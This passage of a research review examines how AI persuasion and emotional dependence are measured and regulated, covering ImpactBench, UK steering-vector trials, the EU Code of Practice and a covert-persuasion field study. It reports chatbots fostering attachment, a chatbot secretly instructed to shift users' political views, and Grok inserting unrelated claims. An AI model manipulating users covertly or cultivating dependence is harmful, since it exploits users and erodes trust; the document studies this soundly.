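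The most recent results come from *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026). The project, led from the MIT Media Lab, covers topics from privacy to creativity and includes a set of tests called "Emotional Dependence". A simulated user talks to the model for up to six rounds and tries to provoke a particular fault, such as claiming to love the user or asking them to keep secrets from their parents. On average, the ten tested models avoided the fault in 35% of conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 59.7%.

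One of the ten was GPT-5.6 Luna, which therefore scored no more than 59.7%. In OpenAI's simulated conversations, 96.5% of replies from the August version of Luna complied with the rules on emotional reliance. The scores can differ this much because the tests define failure differently. OpenAI counts individual replies that break its policy, while ImpactBench fails a whole conversation if the fault appears, and some of its faults are mild. Only one conversation in 60 passed the test against inviting the user to continue or come back. A chatbot might fail that test by saying "let me know how it goes", which a friend or a shop assistant could also say.

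ImpactBench also compares teenagers with adults. Models gave healthy emotional support in 66.7% of the relevant conversations with simulated adults and 58.9% of those with simulated teenagers. The lower figure for teenagers is worrying, but each figure appears to rest on 90 conversations, so the difference is only seven conversations. Another weakness is that two of the tested models also helped run the test. Claude Sonnet 5, which scored best on emotional dependence, played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. Outside experts agreed with Luna's verdicts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

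### Why single replies aren't enough

In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user complained that their sister had given them unwanted advice about their stress at work, and asked whether Gemini 3.7 Flash understood them better than she did. Gemini first distinguished an AI's responses from human understanding. When the user pressed the point, it offered "100% focus" and described itself as a cleaner outlet than "a flawed human conversation", which a test that stopped at the first answer would have missed.

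Warning signs also appear in only a small share of users' messages in real conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined 114 conversations between adults and companion chatbots on Character.AI and Replika, excluding role-play. Signs of emotional overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm to relationships was much rarer than these signs, so a tester who counted every sign as harm would greatly overstate the problem.

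Longer simulated conversations help test for emotional dependence, but they still last only minutes. A simulated user can't start cancelling plans with friends or miss the chatbot when it is gone.

Three studies have followed real users for longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who already used Character.AI.

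| Study | People | Length | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 who talked to a chatbot every weekday; 1,506 who talked to it once | 4 weeks | How strongly the chatbot sought a relationship, the topic, and whether it remembered earlier chats |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text or one of two styles of voice, and the topic |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 at the start, 439 at the end | About 12 months | Nothing |

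### The UK experiments on relationship-seeking

To control a chatbot's warmth precisely, Kirk and colleagues used a "steering vector", a set of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Adding theirs to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B made the model joke, express emotions, claim experiences and show interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. They created five versions, from -1 (the coldest) to +1 (the warmest), and randomly assigned participants to them. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes and covered either personal matters or UK politics.

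After the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking models slightly less engaging than at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more so.

Attachment persisted even as people felt less understood. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those who talked to relationship-seeking models gave ratings 6 points higher, and the difference grew over the month. They were also almost 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single conversation had no reliable effect on this a month later. These results show the gap between wanting and enjoying that Gausen described in her talk.

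Attachment peaked at a warmth level of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also rated 100 existing models and found that the typical 2025 release corresponded to about +0.28, with newer models tending to be warmer. If that trend continues, ordinary chatbots will move closer to the level that produced the most attachment. A developer might reach that level unintentionally, because companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

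At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, although it took extra time. Some were surely just being polite. But people who had talked to it for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as those who had talked to it once, and those who said goodbye reported much more sadness. Many participants also said goodbye to the coldest model, so a goodbye alone is weak evidence of attachment.

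Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings vary from week to week, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the relationship-seeking model also discussed personal matters, it was one more in every 11.

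Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a chat, but a month of use had no detectable effect on anxiety, depression, loneliness or general wellbeing. The margin of error for emotional health was narrow enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than those who had talked to the chatbot only once. The researchers therefore suspect that people who discussed personal matters missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed.

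This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, because participants were randomly assigned to different versions. It probably understates the risk to vulnerable people. The participants were a cross-section of UK adults who talked for a few minutes a day because researchers asked them to, and an average can hide serious harm to a few. Llama 3.1 is also much less capable than today's leading models, which may be better or worse at holding someone's interest.

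### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. Participants either chose their own subjects or received a daily prompt, which was personal for some ("Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life") and impersonal for others. The three modes and three kinds of conversation made nine groups. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI.

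The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether these changes were caused by ChatGPT or by something else, such as a holiday or the weather.

In the best-known result, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to turn to ChatGPT. The result is a reason to watch heavy users, but it doesn't show that cutting their hours would help them.

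The differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause, and they were small. For the same amount of use, people in both voice groups reported less loneliness and less dependence than those who typed. Fang and colleagues had some reason to expect the opposite, since a voice makes a chatbot seem more human. With heavier use, these advantages shrank, and the neutral voice was linked to less socialising and more compulsive use than text. Most people showed little dependence to begin with, and the average score after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

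"Emotional dependence" in the MIT trial and "reliance" in the UK experiment are different measures, so the results on personal conversations may well both be right, even though they seem to disagree. In the MIT trial, personal conversations led to slightly less emotional dependence than conversations on freely chosen subjects. Participants reported whether they felt distressed at being separated from the chatbot and whether they felt they needed it. In the UK experiment, personal conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with conversations about politics. Participants reported whether they wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they used its advice, both of which are natural after a conversation about one's problems.

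### Later trials and a year on Character.AI

Whether a chatbot seems to help lonely people also depends on what the researchers compare it with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness chatbot had better wellbeing by the end than students without it. In another study, texting an AI companion every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person, though the comparison slightly favored the human pairs because they had briefly met beforehand. A chatbot could still be better than nothing and worse than a person, and most of the argument about AI companionship is over whether it takes the place of human contact or is used by people who would otherwise have none.

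Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that chatbots were replacing human contact among people who had chosen to use Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and used it more for companionship. Heavier social use at the end of the study was associated with less time spent with people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

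The study provides only thin evidence that sustained AI companionship causes lower wellbeing, though the word "predicts" in the paper's title is easy to read as a causal claim. Chatbot use at the start had no direct link to wellbeing a year later, and the indirect links were tiny. The researchers measured people's later chatbot use and their time with others in the same final survey, so they can't tell which changed first. For example, someone whose friends have moved away might see fewer people and talk to Character.AI more. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't complete the final survey, and they may have differed from those who did. Even so, this is one of the few studies to last longer than a few weeks, and it covers people who use chatbots habitually.

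### Outside tests of companion apps

Some groups test products directly for parents and schools, who can't wait a year for results. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, advised in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use companion apps such as Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. It has since also assessed general chatbots. Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude directed testers to crisis services when they mentioned self-harm, and kept doing so when they tried to change the subject.

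Common Sense Media recommended that teenagers not use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support. It found that a general assistant can't reliably judge when to give information, when to listen and when to refer someone to a person who can help. Anthropic intends Claude for adults, so the recommendation partly concerns a use the company doesn't allow. It is also a broader judgement than a compliance score. Even if a chatbot passed 90% of OpenAI's under-18 tests, a parent could reasonably decide that a lonely 14-year-old should talk to someone else.

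## Does any law or standard require these tests?

The European Union comes closest to requiring persuasion tests. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks, and a code of practice that most of the big developers have signed lists manipulation as one of those risks. California and New York regulate companion chatbots, but neither state's chatbot law requires a persuasion test. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the largest experiments by agreement with developers.

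### What the EU bans

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned the sale or use in the EU of AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that harm people by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

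A chatbot that frightened pensioners into handing over their savings would presumably break this rule, but one that made users feel guilty for logging off might not, because the harm may not be significant. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the ban applies only when a system causes both process harm and outcome harm.

Article 5 doesn't require any tests. A company could release a model without measuring its persuasiveness and still comply, as long as the model didn't manipulate people in the banned ways.

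### What the Code of Practice requires

The duty to test comes from another part of the Act, which covers "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. One way to do this is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The European Commission (2025) describes the Code's safety chapter as a set of state-of-the-art practices for managing risks from the most advanced models.

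Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code defines harmful manipulation as a deliberate effort to distort what people do or believe, aimed either at a large part of the public or at those who make high-stakes decisions. It lists persuasion, deception and personalised targeting as methods. Long conversations and influence that people can't detect are of particular concern. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's full text on these risks.

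This definition covers mass influence, so a chatbot that ruins one user's life probably falls outside it unless the same happens to a great many people. The definition also gives personalised targeting more prominence than the UK experiments justify, since personal data added less than one percentage point there.

For each of the four risks, the Code requires a signatory to define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The signatory must then test the model with state-of-the-art methods. The testers need a version with as few safeguards as possible, such as a helpful-only model, and they must try as hard to bring out its abilities as a real wrongdoer would. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most tests.

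Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is no more dangerous than one they have already assessed. After release, they have to give some independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. University researchers now have the problem that a released model's refusals hide part of what it can do, and this access would solve it. Signatories usually can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 working days.

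The Code doesn't specify a persuasion test. It lists question sets, simulations and studies with human participants as examples of suitable methods, so a developer could try to comply without recruiting anyone. But the tests also have to be valid outside the laboratory. A strict regulator could reasonably insist on human participants for a claim about how persuasive a model is, because simulated users predicted real people's reactions poorly in the Reddit study.

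Much of this will not be public. Developers send a full report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, but publish summaries only "as necessary".

### Who signed

By August 2025, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign.

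Signing the Code is voluntary, but Meta, which didn't sign, still has to obey the Act and show in some other way that it has assessed systemic risks. Even for companies that signed, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

### The missing manipulation tier

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluator METR, is a sample framework that developers can copy. It describes a hypothetical company, and METR doesn't claim it is enough to make a model safe. Comparing the August and November 2025 versions shows how far manipulation lags behind the other risks.

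For hacking, the August version defines a tier that a developer could already test. A model reaches it if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The November version adds a second tier at 40 hours. For manipulation, METR quotes the Code's definition and notes that "a measurable risk tier should be defined", but leaves the tier blank in both versions.

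METR lists safeguards against manipulation, such as not training a model to influence users covertly. In November it added monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. But without a tier, a developer has no way to decide when a model is dangerous enough to need these safeguards.

The August version suggests Anthropic's 2024 experiment and a study on AI-generated propaganda as examples of persuasion tests. Both concern written text, whereas the Code focuses particularly on conversations.

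In the November version, METR also counts "superhuman" ability in a field such as persuasion among the signs that a model could sabotage its developer's work. Read literally, this may already apply to the models that beat champion debaters in the UK's 2026 experiments, although winning an argument about tax policy is very different from deceiving the engineers who supervise a model.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers manipulation again, but sets no tiers for it. The Code lets signatories use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks it names, which include manipulation. Unless OpenAI has given the AI Office more detail in private, its framework seems to fall short of the Code on this point.

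Google DeepMind's danger level is closer to what the Code requires, although it contains no numbers. xAI would have trouble defending its codeword game as state of the art, because skill at the game may have little to do with changing people's beliefs.

The exemption for models no more dangerous than an earlier one could also cause disputes. To use it, a developer must show that the new model scores no higher on tests of general ability and of the particular risk, apart from minor gains that don't matter. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for which Google reported no new manipulation test, did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on long software projects. Google may not have relied on this exemption, but if it did, it would have trouble calling that gain minor.

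### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office did not have its full powers during the Code's first year. According to Agence Europe, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, said that once those powers took effect in August 2026, developers would have to provide information on request and, where necessary, access to their models. The office can also evaluate a model itself, ask a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's availability. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

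The office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Agence Europe reported that the office had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone.

The office has therefore hired outside help. Its tender for technical assistance was worth €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, and one of its six parts covered harmful manipulation. That part was worth about €1.2 million, compared with €2 million for the part on hacking.

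The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), sets out what the contractors on each risk have to deliver, though the details vary:

- workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm could happen and where to set thresholds
- new tests that only the Commission can see
- a way to fit existing public tests into the same scheme
- a standard procedure and template for reporting results
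- red teaming and studies of how much a model helps wrongdoers, when the office requests them
- regular briefings on new models and incidents

The thresholds may matter most, because they could fill the gap METR left. Developers can't train their models to pass private tests, but outsiders also can't check whether those tests measure anything useful. Published persuasion tests disagree with one another, which suggests that someone should check the private ones.

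FAR.AI, the non-profit that tests whether models will argue for terrorism and other crimes, will do red teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation contract, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its main job for the AI Office is a separate contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI doesn't name the organisation in charge of the manipulation work, and several searches up to December 2026 didn't find it.

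The Technopolis Group, a consultancy, has a contract for "sociotechnical" risks, a separate part of the tender.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but persuasion isn't one of those risks. Under the law, an incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and the model caused it in one of a few listed ways. These include helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control.

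Manipulation could also fall under another item on the law's list, which covers a model that, without meaningful oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Theft includes obtaining money by false pretences, so a model that ran an enormous fraud by itself might qualify. A campaign that swung an election wouldn't, however many voters it deceived, because nobody would have died and the damage would be hard to put a price on.

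The state's companion-chatbot law comes closer to addressing emotional reliance. It has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is an AI and to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe their procedures.

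That number will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more users are in distress, the chatbot has become better at detecting distress, or more people are using it. The number also doesn't cover users who aren't suicidal but have stopped seeing their friends.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbots must also remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at least every three hours in a long conversation. Operators don't have to publish test results or send the state an annual count.

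Neither law requires a company to measure attachment or dependence, even though researchers have questionnaires for both. A reminder every three hours seems a weak remedy for emotional reliance, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is one. Participants in the UK's month-long trial talked for only five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen the reminder.

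### The UK institute has no power to demand a model

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, but developers give it access to unreleased models by agreement. The chairs of the EU's safety chapter praised its recruitment in July 2025 and remarked that it "does not even have regulation to enforce". The institute can publish what it finds about a released model, but a company that doesn't want a persuasion test can decline to provide a helpful-only version.

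This may help explain why the institute's persuasion research consists of large studies of released models rather than regular checks before release. It isn't the whole explanation, since developers give the institute early access for hacking tests.

### Is emotional intelligence in any of these rules?

None of the rules described here treats emotional intelligence as an ability to test. The Code lists 14 kinds of ability that could create systemic risk, including the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive", but not the ability to recognise or respond to emotions. The list isn't exhaustive, so a developer could add emotional skill if it thought this made manipulation easier. The Code also gives public mental health as an example of something a model might endanger, which is probably the strongest basis for having emotional reliance assessed under EU law.

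Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this as a ban on inference from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it would not apply to a chatbot that infers from typed words that an employee is upset.

New York's law comes closest to describing emotional behaviour. Its definition of a companion chatbot includes asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt. But this definition only determines which products the law covers, and companies don't have to assess how well their chatbots ask such questions.

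### Should persuasion tests be compulsory?

The best argument for requiring these tests by law is that developers can stop voluntary ones. OpenAI ran persuasion experiments on real people in 2024, but its GPT-6 Astra card describes no persuasion test, even though models had become far more persuasive by then. The developers that do test use methods so different that nobody can compare their results. Only a developer can supply a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, so a legal duty may be the only reliable way for outsiders to measure what a model could do if misused.

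Critics can reply that no test is yet worth making compulsory. The automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared rank the same models very differently. If a law required one of them, developers would train their models to pass it, and the public might be no safer. The Code leaves the method open, which avoids this danger but also lets a developer choose an easy test and claim success.

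Cost is a weaker objection. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 610 people, which a company that trains models of this size can easily afford. The European Commission's researchers do take cost seriously, and its *New paper in Science* (2026) describes their work on how evaluations can be informative without imposing an excessive burden. Running cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only where the cheap ones raise concern would save money, but for persuasion the cheap tests are unreliable and could miss the models that most need a proper experiment. Delay matters more than cost, since recruiting participants for every minor update would slow releases.

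It is also unclear how a regulator should respond to a high score. A model that persuades people with accurate facts may be helping them, so a limit on persuasiveness alone would penalise good explanations along with propaganda. A useful rule would also have to require measurements of accuracy and manipulative tactics. That is a reason to make developers publish their methods and full results, including control-group results, before anyone sets a limit.

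OpenAI prefers to deal with political manipulation through its usage rules and by investigating accounts that break them. These investigations can expose real campaigns that no test before release would reveal. The AI Office met with signatories on 17 July 2026 and discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

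But usage rules only work if the company enforces them, and it can't sensibly decide how much enforcement a new model needs without knowing how persuasive the model is. The rules also don't bind someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately. The EU's testing duties have a similar gap. For example, the small Llama model that the UK researchers trained to match GPT-4o is far below the size at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk.

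## Do test results predict influence in everyday life?

A chatbot that changes minds in an experiment may have little effect on the public, because most people will never have the kind of conversation the experiment tested. The most direct evidence comes from an eight-week study published in November 2026. A chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views shifted those views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 21.

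### From a test score to a social effect

Suppose a campaign group uses a chatbot to win votes for a new local tax. A voter has to come across the chatbot (exposure), read what it writes (attention), change their mind, still hold the new view on polling day (persistence) and vote (action). If any of these steps doesn't happen, the group gains nothing from that voter.

| Kind of test | Exposure and attention | Change of view | Persistence | Action |
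|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simulated users and games | Not tested | A model acts it out | Not tested | A model acts it out in some games |
| Experiments with paid participants | Researchers pay for it | Measured | Sometimes measured | Sometimes measured, with small stakes |
| Field experiments, in ordinary life | Measured | Measured | Can be measured | Can be measured |

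Tests that use a fixed set of questions don't measure a model's influence on people. In most experiments with people, researchers measure changes in participants' views within minutes of the conversation but don't track later effects.

Getting people to act may also take different methods from changing their views. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models urge UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total. In the second, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

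The chatbots that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, the facts prompt was among the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies.

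One likely reason is that the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, but increased signing mostly among people who already did. The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because all eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. Still, a test that only measures opinions could easily miss a chatbot that is good at getting people who already agree with it to act.

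### What it costs to reach a voter

If a conversation moved opinion by 10 points but only 5% of voters had it (both figures are invented), the average opinion of all voters would move by half a point. If 40% of the effect remained a month later, roughly as in the UK's 2025 study, the remaining shift would be a fifth of a point.

A campaign would struggle to reach even 5% of people with a chatbot they have to choose to talk to. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a chatbot on Meta's social networks and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Text messages got about the same response rate in Wisconsin, where a group supporting the judicial candidate Chris Taylor had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million voters. Just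 over 10,000 replied, according to figures the group gave Wisconsin Public Radio. At that rate, the conversation that moved participants' opinions by 10 points would move average opinion by less than a tenth of a point.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of persuading one more voter to support a policy. They divided the cost of reaching a person by the effect they expected to remain about a month later.

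| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because of the assumptions in the third column. In the experiment, a video and a chatbot each had a lasting effect of about 5 points. The researchers assumed that in the real world the chatbot would keep all of its effect and the advertisement only 1%. That 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they had asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the advertisement's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter.

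Someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start, so the chatbot's effect should shrink less outside paid surveys. It would probably still shrink somewhat, because the people who came from Meta seemed less persuadable or less engaged than the paid survey participants. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14% of its measured size, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530. The published estimates therefore don't establish that AI is the cheaper way to campaign.

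Newer models may have made chatbots more persuasive relative to advertisements. In Chen and colleagues' later experiment, chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about a third, but it wouldn't make people more willing to start a conversation with a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

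A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed at once, but a company might influence people more subtly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether subtle influence would work.

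The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

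The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation shifted it by 0.49. To make these figures easier to interpret, the researchers treated one question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot would have changed the result by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

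One reason for the difference is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. The researchers had chosen it partly because it relates to everyday subjects such as work and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations, so a chatbot with secret instructions about abortion would have had far fewer chances to bring it up.

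Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. Among people who encountered the arguments because of the secret instructions, the estimated shift was still only 0.09 points. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later saw more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The messages may have been too short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

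### What the study means for covert influence

This is good evidence that a company can't change many minds on one issue just by adding a discreet instruction to its chatbot. It is weaker evidence about how covert and open persuasion compare, because the researchers measured the two effects at different times. They surveyed people immediately after the open conversation, but some people in the covert group had last seen an argument weeks before their survey. Among participants whose conversations gave the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was about three times as large as the overall figure. That comparison isn't randomised, but it suggests that some of the covert effect had faded before the survey. The 21-point shift after the open conversation would probably have faded too.

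A determined company could go further than the researchers did by training the model to be persuasive, favouring certain news sources, or slanting its answers on hundreds of subjects for years. Velez and colleagues reply that a stronger effort would be easier to detect, since outsiders can send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes. Even with the study's restrained version, participants were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less keen to keep using it. But they trusted it just as much and sent about as many messages, so a company might lose little business.

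Chatbots have the best opportunity to influence users who raise politics themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% were requests for advice on how to vote. These shares understate how many people use chatbots for politics, because someone who has 100 conversations a month may have only one about the election. In the UK survey described earlier, about 13% of eligible voters had asked a chatbot about election topics in one week.

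### The case for doubting the experiments

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes a blog about AI, calls persuasion in experiments "easy-mode" in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), because participants volunteer their attention and read long messages from a source they tend to trust. Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuading people is easier than getting their attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch add in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) that most studies ignore whether people consider it legitimate for a campaign to use AI on them.

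Participants also hear only one side, whereas a voter in a real campaign hears from opponents, friends and the news. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models discuss conspiracy theories with Americans who were unsure about them. Models that argued for a theory substantially raised belief in it, but a later correction reversed the effect. In everyday life, a correction would help only if it reached the same people.

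Opinions may also be unusually easy to change on subjects people have rarely thought about. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly for this reason, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election. But in experiments during the US, Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots changed people's preferences between well-known candidates, which partly answers this objection.

Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and finds almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is poor evidence about chatbots, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and because watching a video is different from having a conversation. His figures on text messages are more relevant. In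 one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot.

He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. But the report is from 2024 and covers only operations that OpenAI had caught.

### The case for taking them seriously

Small average effects can matter if enough people use the same chatbot. If a covert instruction moved support by 1 percentage point among 50 million users (an invented number), it would change the views of 500,000 people. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

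The experiments measure actions as well as stated opinions. Participants have signed real petitions, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, though the sums were tiny. The evidence on whether the effects last is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a conversation immediately raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points, and five weeks later the effect was about 5 points. In the UK follow-up, little of the original effect remained after five to ten months.

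In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments. But Linch argues that experiments may understate what AI can do, because researchers can't let it lie and manipulate as freely as a criminal would.

The sceptics' argument is strong for election campaigns, which have to persuade a large share of the public to win, but much weaker for fraud. A fraudster who texted a million people and got a 1% response rate would have 10,000 conversations to work with and might need only a few victims.

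### Why automated tests are weaker still

A simulated user never ignores a message or closes the window, so tests with simulated users assume that people see the message and pay attention to it. These tests are also unreliable for measuring whether people change their views, since models in the study of Reddit posts judged arguments very differently from real people.

A better LLM judge wouldn't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely match how many minds it changes. A judge could therefore agree perfectly with human raters and still pick the message that changes fewer minds. They criticised OpenAI's early persuasion tests for the same reason.

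An automated test that measures only one step in persuasion can still be useful. Before the covert phase of their experiment, Velez and colleagues reran participants' real conversations with the secret instructions and counted how often the chatbot would have brought up basic income. The count predicted fairly well who would later see more persuasive messages, but not whose opinion would change.

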